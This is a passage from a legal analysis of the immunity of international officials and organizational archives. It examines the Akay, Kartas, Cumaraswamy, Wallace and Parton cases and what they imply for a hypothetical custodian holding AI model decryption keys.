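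Police arrested Akay at his home in Istanbul on 21 September. They took four computers, three phones and two books, one of them by Gülen. Prosecutors accused him of belonging to an armed terrorist organization, mainly because he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that they said only Gülen's followers used. He said he had downloaded it from Google's app store to discuss Freemasonry with a former foreign minister of Burkina Faso, where Akay had been ambassador.

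The tribunal's statute gives judges the immunities of diplomats "when engaged on the business of the Mechanism". The UN formally asserted Akay's immunity on 25 October and asked Turkey to release him. Turkey replied that he had only functional immunity and that it did not cover the charges. It also cited the Vienna Convention's rule on nationals.

Meron held a public hearing in The Hague in January 2017, but Turkey sent nobody. On 31 January he ordered Turkey to end the proceedings and release Akay by 14 February. He considered the order binding under a Security Council resolution that Turkey had voted for. Turkey argued that he had no power to interfere in a domestic case unrelated to the tribunal's work. The day after the deadline, the trial court in Ankara refused to release Akay, mistakenly calling him a judge of the International Criminal Court in its decision. In March the tribunal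 reported Turkey to the Security Council, which did not force Turkey to comply.

In June 2017 the trial court sentenced Akay to seven and a half years in prison but released him on bail and banned him from leaving Turkey. He resumed work on the Ngirabatware case from home. A year later, the UN Secretary-General reappointed every judge on the tribunal's roster except Akay. Turkey's highest appeal court upheld the conviction in February 2021, and he went to prison.

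In *Case of Aydin Sefa Akay v. Türkiye* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Akay's arrest and pre-trial detention had violated his right to liberty. The Turkish courts had taken more than eight months to examine his immunity in any detail, and that delay alone had made the protection useless. Akay also could not have foreseen their interpretation of his immunity. The Constitutional Court had relied on Section 15, as though he represented Turkey at the UN. The European Court found strong arguments that an international judge cannot represent a state, because the role requires independence. It also thought that the Vienna Convention's rules on a diplomat's own state did not fit a judge whom no state had sent. The state of emergency did not justify the detention either.

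The search of Akay's home was a separate violation. Because he worked there for the tribunal, the judges compared the home to an office and gave it heightened protection, similar to that of a lawyer's office. Turkey argued that he had not mentioned his immunity during the search. The judges replied that the immunity belonged to the UN, so he could not have waived it by staying silent. A key-holder who works from home could rely on both points.

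The European Court stated that it had no jurisdiction to decide on Akay's immunity as such, and could only assess whether Turkey had a proper legal basis for detaining him and searching his home. *The Immunity of International Judges in Their Home Countries*, an article published by the American Society of International Law, therefore goes slightly too far when it describes the judgment as confirming his immunity.

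Turkey had to pay Akay €21,100 in damages and €7,000 in costs, but it did not have to release him, because the judges considered his prison sentence separate from the pre-trial detention they had found unlawful. The judgment became final that September. *On an International Judge's Immunity*, published by the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, asks whether Turkey had really lost. Akay's detention and conviction had apparently led to his non-reappointment, which ended his personal immunity, and Turkey then used the non-reappointment in its defence. This seems a fair criticism of the UN as well as of Turkey. An organization that wants to protect a detained official should at least keep her in post until the case is over.

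### Moncef Kartas

Moncef Kartas, a Tunisian and German citizen, was an arms expert on the UN panel that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. According to a submission published by the United Nations (2020), he had held the post since 2016. Tunisian police arrested him when he arrived in Tunis on 26 March 2019 and accused him of spying. According to The National's *UN tells Tunisia to release Libya sanctions expert*, the interior ministry said it had seized confidential documents and banned equipment for intercepting communications. His supporters said the equipment was a receiver for publicly available flight data, which he used to look for planes that might be breaking the embargo.

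The UN sent Tunisia four legal notes in the first weeks. In May, after reviewing documents on the case, it formally claimed immunity for Kartas and asked Tunisia to drop the charges, according to News24's *UN demands Tunisia drop charges against arms expert* (2019). The UN's spokesman called this diplomatic immunity. The German government more accurately called it functional immunity under the General Convention and said that Kartas had been on an official mission when the police detained him, according to German Practice in International Law's *Germany weighs in on immunity of German-Tunisian UN arms expert*.

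Business Recorder reported Tunisia's answer that he had no immunity because he had entered on his Tunisian passport and the allegations did not concern his UN work. The passport argument contradicts the Mazilu opinion, and Tunisia is not among the states the ICJ listed as having reservations about nationals. The argument about his work could matter at a trial, but it does not justify the arrest if he was on a mission at the time, because experts on mission are immune from arrest whatever the charge.

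A Tunisian court released Kartas on bail on 21 May, eight weeks after his arrest, and he left the country with the charges still pending. Germany's support may have helped him, whereas Mazilu and Akay had no second government to speak for them.

### Meng Hongwei

Meng Hongwei was both president of Interpol and China's vice-minister of public security. Interpol's presidency is part-time, and a secretary general runs the organization from Lyon. Meng disappeared on a trip to China in September 2018. Interpol asked Beijing for clarification, and on 7 October China announced that he was under investigation. Interpol received his resignation the same day and accepted it. In January 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. His wife says the case is political.

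Interpol does not appear to have publicly claimed immunity for Meng, and a claim would have been weak. Interpol is not part of the UN, so the General Convention did not protect him, and its headquarters agreement with France did not bind China. Functional immunity as an Interpol official would also not have covered the bribery charges, because they concerned his Chinese posts.

Meng's resignation is more relevant to a custodian. Romania tried to persuade Mazilu to give up his report, and when he refused, it had to keep obstructing him. Once Meng resigned, Interpol had no serving president to defend. Its secretary general later said he had no reason to suspect that the resignation was forced, but it is hard to see how he could have known. A custodian could refuse to accept a detained key-holder's resignation until it had spoken to her in private.

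### Having immunity and enforcing it at home

Mazilu, Akay and Kartas all had immunity under a treaty that bound their own governments. They could enforce that immunity at home only if someone was willing to apply the treaty against the government. Akay's trial court asked the ministries of foreign affairs and justice for their views, and its reasoning on immunity closely follows a letter the foreign ministry had already sent to prosecutors. If a court treats the government's interpretation of the treaty as conclusive, it gives an official very little protection from that government.

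An official arrested by her own state loses the help her government could give if a foreign state arrested her, such as protesting, threatening to retaliate or negotiating an exchange. The organization may be the only one to take up her case, and it often has staff and projects in that country that it does not want to put at risk. The Houthi authorities in Yemen have detained dozens of Yemeni UN employees despite repeated UN protests.

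A human rights court can help, but some states, such as China, are not subject to one. Turkey belongs to the European system, but Akay still waited seven and a half years after his arrest for the European judgment. The police had his four computers, and any decryption key on them, on the first day. A custodian therefore has reason to consider where its key-holders live and what they take home.

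## Who decides that an act was official: the Cumaraswamy opinion

Turkey told the UN that Judge Akay's immunity did not cover the charges against him, and Tunisia said much the same about Kartas. Such disputes arise because functional immunity protects only official acts, and somebody has to decide which acts those are. Immunity does little for an official if the courts of the state that wants to punish her have the last word, but an organization with the last word could put its staff beyond the reach of any court just by calling their acts official. Under the International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), an advisory opinion about a magazine interview, national courts must give the UN Secretary-General's view very great weight, but it is not final.

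### Four lawsuits over one interview

Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, became the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers in 1994. The Commission on Human Rights had asked him to investigate attacks on courts and lawyers anywhere in the world, and by August 1995 he was looking into complaints about his own country. He said in a press statement that complaints were "rife" that highly placed people, some of them in business, were manipulating Malaysia's justice system.

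That November a London-based magazine, International Commercial Litigation, quoted him saying almost the same thing. He said that one commercial case, Ayer Molek, looked like "a very obvious, perhaps even glaring example of judge-choosing". He added that he had not finished his investigation and that it would be unfair to name anyone.

Two companies, MBf Capital and MBf Northern Securities, thought readers would take this as accusing them of corruption, and threatened to sue. Before the end of 1995 the UN asked Malaysia to tell its courts that Cumaraswamy was immune. The companies sued him anyway in December 1996, for 60 million ringgit. Three more suits followed in 1997. According to Malaysiakini's *Last of defamation suits against UN Special Rapporteur to be withdrawn* (2001), the other plaintiffs were the lawyer V. K. Lingam, the businessman Vincent Tan with two of his companies, and the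 firms Insas and Megapolitan Nominees. The four claims totalled 280 million ringgit, or US$112 million according to the International Court of Justice's press release.

The UN's chief lawyer concluded that Cumaraswamy had given the interview in his official capacity. The magazine had used his UN title, and he had talked about the kind of allegation the UN had appointed him to investigate. On 7 March 1997 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, confirmed this in a note, which Cumaraswamy filed in court.

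Five days later Malaysia's foreign minister filed his own certificate, although UN lawyers had objected to a draft. The minister confirmed that Cumaraswamy was a special rapporteur, and wrote that he was immune "only" for what he said and did in the course of his mission. That is what the General Convention provides, but the minister did not say whether Cumaraswamy had given the interview in the course of his mission, and he did not mention Annan's note. The UN repeatedly asked him to amend the certificate, and he refused.

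In June 1997 the High Court in Kuala Lumpur declined to dismiss the first suit. The judge regarded Annan's note as an opinion that did not bind her, and found the minister's certificate so bland that it left room for interpretation. She would decide on immunity only after a full trial. She also ordered Cumaraswamy to pay costs and to file his defence within 14 days.

The Court of Appeal agreed with her in October. *Fiat justitia, ruat coelum* (Shanmuganathan, 2001), a law journal article that sides with the Malaysian courts, quotes the judgment at length. The judges rejected the claim that the Secretary-General could exclude a court's power to find facts "by the stroke of his pen". They also read Cumaraswamy's mandate themselves and found nothing in it that authorized him to give press interviews. The presiding judge, who had sat in one of the cases Cumaraswamy discussed in the interview,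 refused to step aside.

In February 1998 Malaysia's highest court, the Federal Court, refused to hear a further appeal. Its judges described Cumaraswamy as "an unpaid, part-time provider of information" rather than a sovereign or a full diplomat. By August he had received bills totalling 860,000 ringgit (about US$215,000) for the other side's costs in the two higher courts. He had also resigned from the law firm where he had worked for thirty years.

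Annan sent a Canadian lawyer, Yves Fortier, to Kuala Lumpur twice to negotiate. Malaysia got the lawsuits paused, but the two sides could not agree on a settlement. In August 1998 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the ICJ for an opinion.

### The Court's reasoning

Annan had wanted to ask whether the Secretary-General has "exclusive authority" to decide whether an expert was acting in the course of a mission. The Council rewrote the question to ask whether Section 22 of the General Convention applied to Cumaraswamy in the circumstances, and what Malaysia's legal obligations were. The Court answered that question and did not rule on exclusive authority.

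The Court could quickly establish that Cumaraswamy was an expert on mission because Malaysia had conceded it. After the Mazilu opinion, it also made no difference that he was a Malaysian being sued in Malaysia.

The Court then had to decide whether Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission. It reasoned that the Secretary-General has to assess whether UN staff and experts were doing their jobs, because he has the main responsibility for protecting them. It found that Annan had assessed this correctly. Special rapporteurs routinely talk to the press about their investigations, and the article had identified Cumaraswamy by his UN title several times. The Commission on Human Rights knew about the lawsuits when it renewed his mandate in April 1997, and presumably would not have renewed it if it thought he had exceeded it. The Court did not consider it its role to judge how well he had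 chosen his words.

In its most important passage, which concerns other cases, the opinion says that a national court deciding on the immunity of a UN agent should learn immediately of any finding the Secretary-General has made. That finding creates a presumption, which the court may set aside only for "the most compelling reasons". The judge therefore starts from the position that the finding is right, and anyone who disagrees has to supply those reasons.

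Judges can apply the presumption only if they know about the finding, so the government has to pass it on to them. Malaysia's government had not done this, and the foreign minister had not mentioned the finding in his certificate. The Court held that Malaysia had breached its obligations under the UN Charter and the General Convention.

The Malaysian courts had also acted too late. Judges must decide on immunity before they hear the rest of the case, because immunity from legal process is meant to spare people the trial as well as the verdict. In the Court's view, making Cumaraswamy defend himself first had nullified "the essence of the immunity rule". Malaysia was responsible for this even though its courts are independent of its government, because international law attributes the acts of a state's courts to the state. The Court also said that Cumaraswamy must not bear any costs the Malaysian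 courts imposed on him.

| Conclusion | Votes | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Section 22 applied to Cumaraswamy as a special rapporteur | 14–1 | Koroma |
| He was immune from every kind of legal process over the interview | 14–1 | Koroma |
| The government had to inform its courts of the Secretary-General's finding | 13–2 | Oda, Koroma |
| The courts had to decide on immunity promptly and first | 14–1 | Koroma |
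| He must not bear costs that the courts imposed | 15–0 | None |
| The government had to send the opinion to its courts | 13–2 | Oda, Koroma |

The presumption appears only in the Court's reasoning and the judges did not vote on it, so a government that wanted to avoid it could argue that it was not part of the formal answer. That argument has become harder to make since October 2025, when the Court applied the same rule in its opinion on Israel and UNRWA.

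### What might count as a compelling reason

The Court gave no example of a compelling reason in 1999. It also did not have to test the presumption, because it looked at the circumstances itself and agreed with Annan. It is unknown what the Court would have done if the evidence had contradicted his finding.

The facts of the case suggest that some reasons are probably not compelling enough to set aside the presumption. The Malaysian Court of Appeal had read Cumaraswamy's mandate more narrowly than the UN did, and the High Court had given a short official note little value as evidence. If either counted as a compelling reason, the presumption would have failed in the case where the Court announced it. A complaint that an official's words were unfair or harmful is probably not enough either, since the Court declined to consider whether Cumaraswamy had chosen his words well.

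Compelling reasons of a more basic kind are easier to imagine. The Secretary-General might have confused two people with the same name, the act might have taken place before the mission began, or somebody might have bribed the official who drafted the finding. A judge might also refuse to accept that spying of the kind Gubitchev was convicted of was UN work, whatever the Secretary-General said. These examples are guesses. A claim that national security required an exception would be much harder to assess, particularly if the government kept its evidence secret.

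The opinion also leaves some procedural matters open. The Court referred to "any finding" on immunity, so a finding that an act was private should presumably carry the same weight, and an official would then find it very difficult to claim immunity against the organization's wishes. The Court did not say what judges should do if the Secretary-General says nothing, as in the case of Enger and Chernyayev. The presumption also arises only once he makes a finding, and a government might obtain a decryption key in an afternoon. The UN took almost five weeks to assert Akay's immunity after his arrest.

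### Malaysia's case and Judge Koroma's dissent

Malaysia had a respectable argument that courts should decide whether an act was official. The General Convention does not say who decides, and Malaysia's lawyers pointed out that courts normally decide how far other immunities in international law extend. The UN relied on the Secretary-General's power to waive an expert's immunity when the immunity would impede justice. The case note *Difference Relating to Immunity From Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (2000) identifies a gap in this reasoning, since nobody can waive an immunity until it is clear that the immunity covers the act. One possible reply is that the power to waive would be of very little use if any court could first declare that there was nothing to waive. That supports giving the Secretary-General's view a lot of weight, but it hardly shows that the drafters meant that view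 to be final.

Malaysia's government was also in an awkward position. Private plaintiffs had brought the suits, and the UN wanted the government to intervene in court on behalf of a man whose job was to protect judges from interference. A duty to pass on the Secretary-General's finding is a sensible compromise, because the judges get the information and still make the decision. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of his separate opinion, Judge Francisco Rezek wanted more, writing that a government must argue for the immunity in court as vigorously as it defends its own interests there.

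In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1999), Abdul Koroma, the only judge to vote against immunity, objected mainly to how the majority had reached its answer. He thought the Court should have investigated for itself whether Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission, which he considered a question of both law and fact. The Court could give the Secretary-General's finding due weight, but nothing in the Convention made that finding conclusive. Koroma also thought that a special rapporteur's habit of talking to the press does not entitle him to say things outside his mandate.

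Koroma also thought that the Court should have refused to answer. In his view, the real disagreement was about the Secretary-General's authority, but the Council had instead asked a question whose answer Malaysia had already partly conceded. He argued that courts should not formally endorse one side's position. He also believed the Convention required Malaysia to respect the immunity but left it free to choose how. On that view, a government could withhold the Secretary-General's finding from its judges without breaking any rule, provided the judges upheld the immunity in the end.

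His complaint about the evidence has some force. The Court relied heavily on what UN bodies thought of the UN's own expert, including a letter the High Commissioner for Human Rights wrote in October 1998, well after the lawsuits began. Shanmuganathan points out that the UN could equally have renewed Cumaraswamy's mandate to protect him. The majority could have made more of the August 1995 press statement, as Oda did in his separate opinion. In that statement, Cumaraswamy said almost the same thing as special rapporteur three months before the interview appeared. It is stronger evidence than anything the UN wrote later, because nobody had yet threatened to sue and it is therefore harder to dismiss as self-serving.

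Shanmuganathan also objects on behalf of the plaintiffs, whom he compares to David facing Goliath. He argues that a company whose reputation is damaged by an interview loses the chance to sue because the organization whose expert gave the interview says it was an official act. The Court held that the UN may still owe compensation, but that such claims must be settled under Section 29 rather than in national courts. This helps the plaintiffs only if the UN offers them a procedure.

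The best argument against letting national courts disregard the Secretary-General's view came from the Court's vice-president, Christopher Weeramantry. UN experts work for all the member states and may do the same job in dozens of countries. If every national court could disregard that view, an expert could be immune in one country and liable in the next for the same words. States that took part in the case were cautious, however. According to Koroma, the United States called the Secretary-General's views "highly relevant", Britain wanted courts to give them due weight, and Italy thought it would go too far to make courts halt proceedings until the dispute was settled internationally. The presumption goes further than the American or British wording, but not as far as the UN wanted.

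### Ordinary opinions and decisive ones

Only states can be parties to a lawsuit at the ICJ, so the UN could not sue Malaysia there. It could only ask for an advisory opinion, and ordinary advisory opinions, such as those on Mazilu and UNRWA, are not binding.

Section 30 of the General Convention uses the same procedure to settle disputes between the UN and a member state about the Convention. The UN asks for an advisory opinion, and both sides must accept it "as decisive". The Cumaraswamy request was the first to invoke Section 30. The Court explained that its role was still advisory. The opinion bound Malaysia because Malaysia had joined the Convention without reservations in 1957, and so had agreed in advance to treat it as binding. Romania had refused to agree to this.

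Neither Cumaraswamy nor the Secretary-General could request an advisory opinion himself. Only authorized UN bodies may do so, so the Secretary-General had to persuade the Economic and Social Council. The Council agreed without a vote, though it had been divided over the request in Mazilu's case. The Court gave the request priority but still took almost nine months, and by then more than two years had passed since the first writ. A state that ignores a decisive opinion breaches the Convention, but the Charter's provision for the Security Council to enforce the Court's judgments does not mention advisory opinions.

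### Back in the Malaysian courts

Malaysia acknowledged that Section 30 bound it, but when Cumaraswamy asked the High Court to strike out the suit by Insas and Megapolitan, a registrar ruled that the opinion was not binding and refused. Cumaraswamy appealed to R. K. Nathan, a judge of the same court. In *Insas Bhd and Another v. Dato’ Param Cumaraswamy* (2000), Nathan held on 7 July that the opinion did bind Malaysian courts, and struck out the suit.

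He also ordered each side to pay its own costs, saying this would best serve the interests of justice. The International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ welcomes decision to uphold immunity of UN Special Rapporteur* (2000) called that explanation partisan rather than judicial. Malaysiakini reported that the order contradicted the International Court of Justice's opinion. Strictly read, it may not have, because the opinion protected Cumaraswamy from costs that the courts imposed on him and did not mention his own lawyers' fees. But immunity protects a person much less if he still has to pay for years of litigation after winning.

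Nathan had also questioned whether the UN should have asked a Malaysian to investigate Malaysia's judges. Annan protested to the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, that Cumaraswamy had a worldwide mandate and a duty to investigate complaints wherever they arose.

The other three suits continued. As late as March 2001, according to Cumaraswamy's solicitors, the judge in the MBf case indicated that he did not consider himself bound by the opinion. Lingam and Tan gave notice in May that they were dropping their suits, and the MBf companies then did the same. Cumaraswamy remarked that it had taken the plaintiffs almost five years to realize he was immune. Others sued over the same article had no UN immunity, and a lawyer and a law firm among them settled out of court.

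### Courts that decide for themselves

National courts sometimes uphold immunity when they decide the question on their own. Sundra Rajoo, a former director of the Asian International Arbitration Centre in Kuala Lumpur, pleaded not guilty in March 2019 to three charges of criminal breach of trust involving one million ringgit. He asked the High Court to declare him immune for what he had done in office. The judge agreed, because Malaysian law gave the centre's senior officers this protection (The Malaysian Insight, *Ex-arbitration centre chief has immunity, rules court*). In January 2020 a criminal court dismissed the charges while the government was still appealing (The Malaysian Insight, *Court dismisses CBT charges against Sundra Rajoo*, 2020). Even with this favourable result, he faced criminal prosecution for nine months.

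The outcome depends heavily on which question the judge asks. The American judges in the espionage cases asked whether spying was part of the accused men's UN jobs. In January 2000 the Supreme Court of the Philippines took a more dangerous approach. Prosecutors had charged Jeffrey Liang, an economist at the Asian Development Bank in Manila, with slandering a colleague. A lower court dropped the case after the foreign ministry wrote that he was immune. The Supreme Court defensibly refused to take the ministry's letter at face value, but it also held that slander could not be an official act because the law does not allow anyone to commit a crime in the name of official duty.

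If judges applied that reasoning generally, immunity from prosecution would protect only people who had not committed an offence. The ICJ avoided this problem in 1999 by asking whether Cumaraswamy was doing his job when he spoke, and leaving aside whether he had defamed anyone. The difference would be crucial for a key-holder prosecuted for refusing a court order to hand over the key. Under the Philippine approach, her refusal could not be official because it was an offence, whereas a judge following the ICJ would ask whether guarding the key was her job.

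### An officer who can certify

The presumption works for the UN partly because it is clear that the Secretary-General is the person entitled to make the finding. The Charter makes him the organization's chief administrative officer, and the General Convention gives him the power to waive immunity. A judge in Kuala Lumpur had no reason to doubt that Kofi Annan could speak for the UN, although she gave little weight to what he had written.

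A custodian set up within the UN could rely on the Secretary-General in the same way. An independent custodian would have no equivalent officer unless its treaty created one with the power to certify which acts were official. The treaty would also have to state how much weight national courts must give the certificate, because the ICJ derived its rule from the UN's own Charter and Convention. Without these provisions, a court in country A might receive letters from the custodian's director, its chief engineer and A's foreign ministry, and would be free to choose among them. An independent custodian also could not ask the ICJ for an opinion to settle the dispute, since only UN bodies and specialized agencies can be authorized to request one.

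## Subpoenas and court orders for an organization's information

A government can call an official as a witness to learn what she knows, without accusing her of anything. A subpoena orders a person to testify or hand over documents, and anyone who ignores it risks a fine or jail for contempt. In the United States, both courts and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. Someone who wanted to find out what a custodian stores, or which employees control the keys, might well start with a subpoena.

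An international organization has two separate grounds for objecting to a subpoena, one of which is the official's immunity. Making an official testify about her work is legal process over her official acts, so the organization can object. It can do the same for former staff, as Szasz and Ingadottir point out in *The UN and the ICC* (2001). However, Section 18 of the General Convention may leave a gap for things officials only see, because it covers only what they say, write and do. For example, a court could probably make a UN clerk describe a stabbing he saw in the lobby.

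The inviolability of the organization's archives also protects its information. Section 4 of the General Convention protects the UN's archives and "all documents belonging to it or held by it", wherever they are, so a UN file left in a taxi is as inviolable as one in a safe in New York. Kaiser (2017), in *Does the Inviolability of Archives Lead to a Catch-22 Situation?*, adds that the protection does not depend on a document's medium or level of secrecy. But inviolability does not stop a court from asking a witness what she remembers, so the organization also needs functional immunity for its officials.

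The clauses on archives differ most in how clearly they cover papers that have left the building.

| Text | What is inviolable | Papers in someone else's hands |
|---|---|---|
| General Convention, Section 4 | Archives and all documents the UN owns or holds | Covered if they belong to the UN |
| World Bank's founding treaties | "The archives" | Not mentioned |
| International Criminal Court agreement, Article 7 | Archives, papers in any form, and material sent to or from the Court | Covered "by whomsoever held" if they belong to the Court |
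| US International Organizations Immunities Act | The archives | Not mentioned for archives, although other property is immune from search whoever holds it |

### World Bank Group v. Wallace

In 2010 the World Bank began to receive tips that people working for SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company, planned to bribe Bangladeshi officials. The company wanted a contract to supervise construction of the Padma bridge in Bangladesh, a $2.9 billion project that the Bank was helping to finance. The Bank's anti-corruption unit investigated and gave the Canadian police copies of whistleblowers' emails and its own reports. The police relied on this material to get permission for wiretaps, and prosecutors later charged four men with bribery.

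To get the wiretap evidence excluded, the accused had to challenge the sworn statement that the police had used to obtain permission for the wiretaps. According to the law firm Steptoe, the officer in charge had made no handwritten notes and had lost his electronic documents in a computer failure. The defence therefore sought the Bank's side of the correspondence, asking the Ontario Superior Court to order two senior Bank investigators to appear and bring their records.

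The Bank regarded itself as immune and did not attend the hearing, which left Judge Ian Nordheimer with very little evidence on the immunity claim. Global Compliance News quotes his complaint about this "measure of disrespect". In December 2014 he ordered the Bank to produce the records. He accepted that the Bank would normally have immunity, but held that it had waived that immunity by taking part in the prosecution, reasoning that it had to accept the burdens of a criminal case if it wanted the benefits. The Bank had given its findings to the police, let one of its investigators testify at a preliminary hearing, and asked for the wiretap material for its own use.

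He also interpreted the archives clause narrowly. According to Law Times' *Partial voluntary disclosure of documents did not amount to waiver of immunity*, he concluded that the investigators' documents were not archives, and that "inviolable" meant only that nobody could search for them or seize them, so a court could still order the Bank to hand them over. On this reading, the clause would have given very little protection, since a judge who can jail people for contempt rarely needs a police search to obtain documents.

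The Bank appealed directly to the Supreme Court of Canada, which unanimously set the order aside in *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016). The Court held that "archives" means the Bank's entire collection of stored documents, including current ones, and that "inviolable" rules out compelled production as well as search and seizure.

The Court treated waiver differently for documents and for people. The archives clause does not mention waiver, so the Bank cannot lose that protection through its conduct. It may still share copies, which are no longer part of its archives once they leave its premises. The Canadian police therefore could not have used the Bank's immunity to keep the copies they had received from the defence. The clause on staff allows waiver, but the Court held that a waiver must be express. If judges could infer one, the Bank would have to argue about the meaning of its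 conduct in the courts of every member state, and might get a different answer in each.

The Court also refused to make the Bank show that it needed immunity in this case, because its founding treaties contain no such condition. Three years earlier, the same court had applied a test of necessity to a fisheries organization because the Canadian order granting that organization immunity required one. The founders of a custodian should therefore be careful with treaty phrases such as "to the extent necessary for its functions", which can let a judge in country A decide how much protection the custodian needs.

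### The fairness of the trial

The accused objected that the Bank had started the criminal case against them, chosen which documents the police would see, and then refused to show the rest to the defence. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA) argued in the Supreme Court that an organization can become so involved in a prosecution that the courts should treat its immunity as waived. The organization's files might contain evidence that helps the accused, who are entitled to a full defence.

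The Supreme Court held that the accused would have lost under ordinary Canadian law even if the Bank had had no immunity, and it did not try to balance this right against the immunity. A challenge to a wiretap depends on whether the police officer who swore the statement knew, or should have known, that parts of it were wrong, not on whether the accused are guilty. The defence had to show a reasonable likelihood that the Bank's files would help answer that question, and it did not. A mistake in the Bank's own investigation would have been relevant only if it helped show what the officer knew or should have known.

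This made the case easier than the next one may be. If an accused person could show that the Bank held a document proving his innocence, the Court's interpretation of the treaties would still let the Bank withhold it. Kaiser argues that convincing evidence of such a document would itself create reasonable doubt, so the prosecution would fail even without the Bank's cooperation. That seems right for an accused person who has such evidence, but it does little for one who has no way of finding out what is in the files.

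The accused turned out not to need the Bank's files, because Nordheimer excluded the wiretaps in January 2017. According to The Wire's *Did a Canada Court Really Clear Bangladesh Officials of Corruption*, he found that the original police application rested on "speculation, gossip and rumour". The prosecution then offered no evidence, and the three men still on trial were acquitted. Nordheimer had ruled only on the wiretap application, but Bangladeshi ministers claimed the outcome proved the whole corruption story false.

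### The American rule on officers and employees

The World Bank was defending investigators who did not want to testify, in a country whose prosecutors supported its claim. In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act sets the rule for such staff. Under FindLaw's text of *22 U.S.C. § 288d*, officers and employees are immune from lawsuits and legal process over their official acts if those acts also fall "within their functions" and the organization has not waived the immunity.

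The General Convention does not require that an act fall within the official's functions. Suppose a custodian's director asks its accountant to help with a release because the key-holder is ill. The accountant has acted in an official capacity, but where that condition applies, a prosecutor could argue that releasing models is not one of an accountant's functions. A custodian with American staff would therefore want to write such duties into their job descriptions in advance.

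The rule protects American citizens too. The Act excludes them from its immigration and registration privileges, but the next subsection, on official acts, makes no such exception. The rule also gives staff more stable protection than their employer has. The organization's own immunity from suit is the same as a foreign government's, and in 2019 the US Supreme Court held that this means the narrower immunity governments have today, which often does not cover commercial activity. The rule on staff does not mention foreign governments, so the decision did not change it. However, GovInfo's *"International organization" defined; authority of President* shows that the President may withdraw any single privilege, including this one, and may do so for the staff alone.

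### Robert Parton's boxes

The Act and the General Convention did little to help the UN in 2005, when a former investigator obeyed a subpoena. Robert Parton had been senior counsel to the UN-appointed committee investigating corruption in the $64 billion Oil-for-Food programme, through which Iraq had sold oil under UN supervision to pay for food and medicine. He resigned in April 2005 because he thought the committee, headed by former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, was being too lenient towards the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. Volcker denied that it was. Parton kept confidential documents from the inquiry when he left.

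On 29 April the House International Relations Committee subpoenaed him. The UN maintained that he had immunity and did not have to hand anything over. But he also faced a threat of contempt of Congress, a crime that carries up to a year in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Oil-for-Food Inquiry Papers*. He complied on 5 May. The Washington Times (2005) reported that he handed over more than half a dozen boxes of documents, as well as audiotapes.

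The next day, Volcker asked for everything back. He warned that a leak could endanger witnesses and said the inquiry was dealing "in some cases with lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Says Congress Jeopardizing U.N. Inquiry*. The House committee's chairman, Henry Hyde, refused, according to JURIST's *Congressional committee chair rejects call for return of UN oil-for-food documents* (2005). Other congressional committees also wanted the material, and one issued its own subpoena the day after the handover.

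On 9 May, in federal court in Washington, the UN side sued Parton, whom the inquiry's spokesman accused of stealing the documents. It did not sue Congress, probably because the US Constitution largely shields congressional committees from lawsuits over their subpoenas. Judge Ricardo Urbina ordered Parton not to distribute the documents for ten days, but his order did not affect Hyde's subpoena or the boxes that Hyde already had.

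The judge issued a second ten-day order while the inquiry negotiated with the two other committees that had subpoenaed Parton. In June he renewed the restraining order for the fourth time, according to JURIST's *Judge extends TRO on release of taken Oil-for-Food inquiry documents* (2005). Such orders only keep things as they are while the parties argue or negotiate. These orders protected whatever Parton had not yet passed on and gave the UN something to bargain with, but they did not establish that he was immune.

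The UN had a fairly strong legal argument. The United States had joined the General Convention in 1970, and if the papers belonged to the UN, Section 4 made them inviolable in Parton's home as well as in the inquiry's offices. *Wallace* held that copies lose their protection once they leave the organization, but it would not necessarily have weakened the UN's claim, because the Bank had sent its copies to the police deliberately, whereas Parton had taken the papers without permission. Britain's highest court drew that distinction in a 1980s case about the International Tin Council, holding that documents lost their protection if someone with authority had passed them to an outsider, but not if an employee had done so without authority.

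A committee of Congress could argue that the Immunities Act does not protect organizations from a legislature's subpoena, because the Act protects them from "judicial process" and a committee is not a court. The argument is weaker for staff, because the Act's provision on staff refers to "legal process". It is weaker still against the General Convention, which protects the UN itself from "every form of legal process".

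None of this could help once Parton was willing to comply with the subpoena. Immunity prevents a government from forcing officials to talk, but only their duty of confidentiality to the organization prevents them from talking willingly. The UN therefore relied on Parton's confidentiality agreement when it went to court, ten days after the subpoena and four days after he had handed over the boxes. A duty of confidentiality is much harder to enforce against former employees, who cannot be fired and may believe that they are exposing wrongdoing. They also have to weigh a possible lawsuit from their old employer against a threat of jail from their own government.

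The result can be different if the body that receives the evidence is willing to enforce the organization's claim. In 1999 prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wanted to call a former interpreter for the International Committee of the Red Cross, who was willing to testify. The Red Cross objected that warring parties would stop letting its staff visit prisoners if those staff could later appear as witnesses, and the judges excluded the testimony. They could do this because nobody had heard it yet. Parton's case would have been much the same if Hyde had agreed to send the boxes back unopened.

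For a custodian, the danger is greater with a key than with documents. If Hyde had returned the boxes, Congress might have been unable to use much of their contents. But a government that has already used a key to decrypt a model loses nothing by returning the key. Courts also find it hard to protect a secret once it is public. In 2014 the English Court of Appeal held that lawyers could use a leaked American embassy cable that newspapers had already published, even though diplomatic archives are inviolable.

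### Cooperation without compulsion

Organizations usually try to avoid a dispute over a subpoena by offering some of the information voluntarily. The simplest way is to send copies of selected documents, as the World Bank did before the *Wallace* case. The Bank had made 158 referrals to authorities in 62 countries since July 2009, according to Global Compliance News. An organization can remove informants' names first, but it must assume that the copies will reach the defence and perhaps the newspapers.

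If a court needs an official's testimony, the organization can waive the official's immunity for certain subjects only. The UN did this for Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded its peacekeepers in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. He testified at the UN's Rwanda tribunal in 1998, in the trial of former mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu, under a waiver limited to matters directly relevant to the charges. A UN lawyer came to court to explain the limits.

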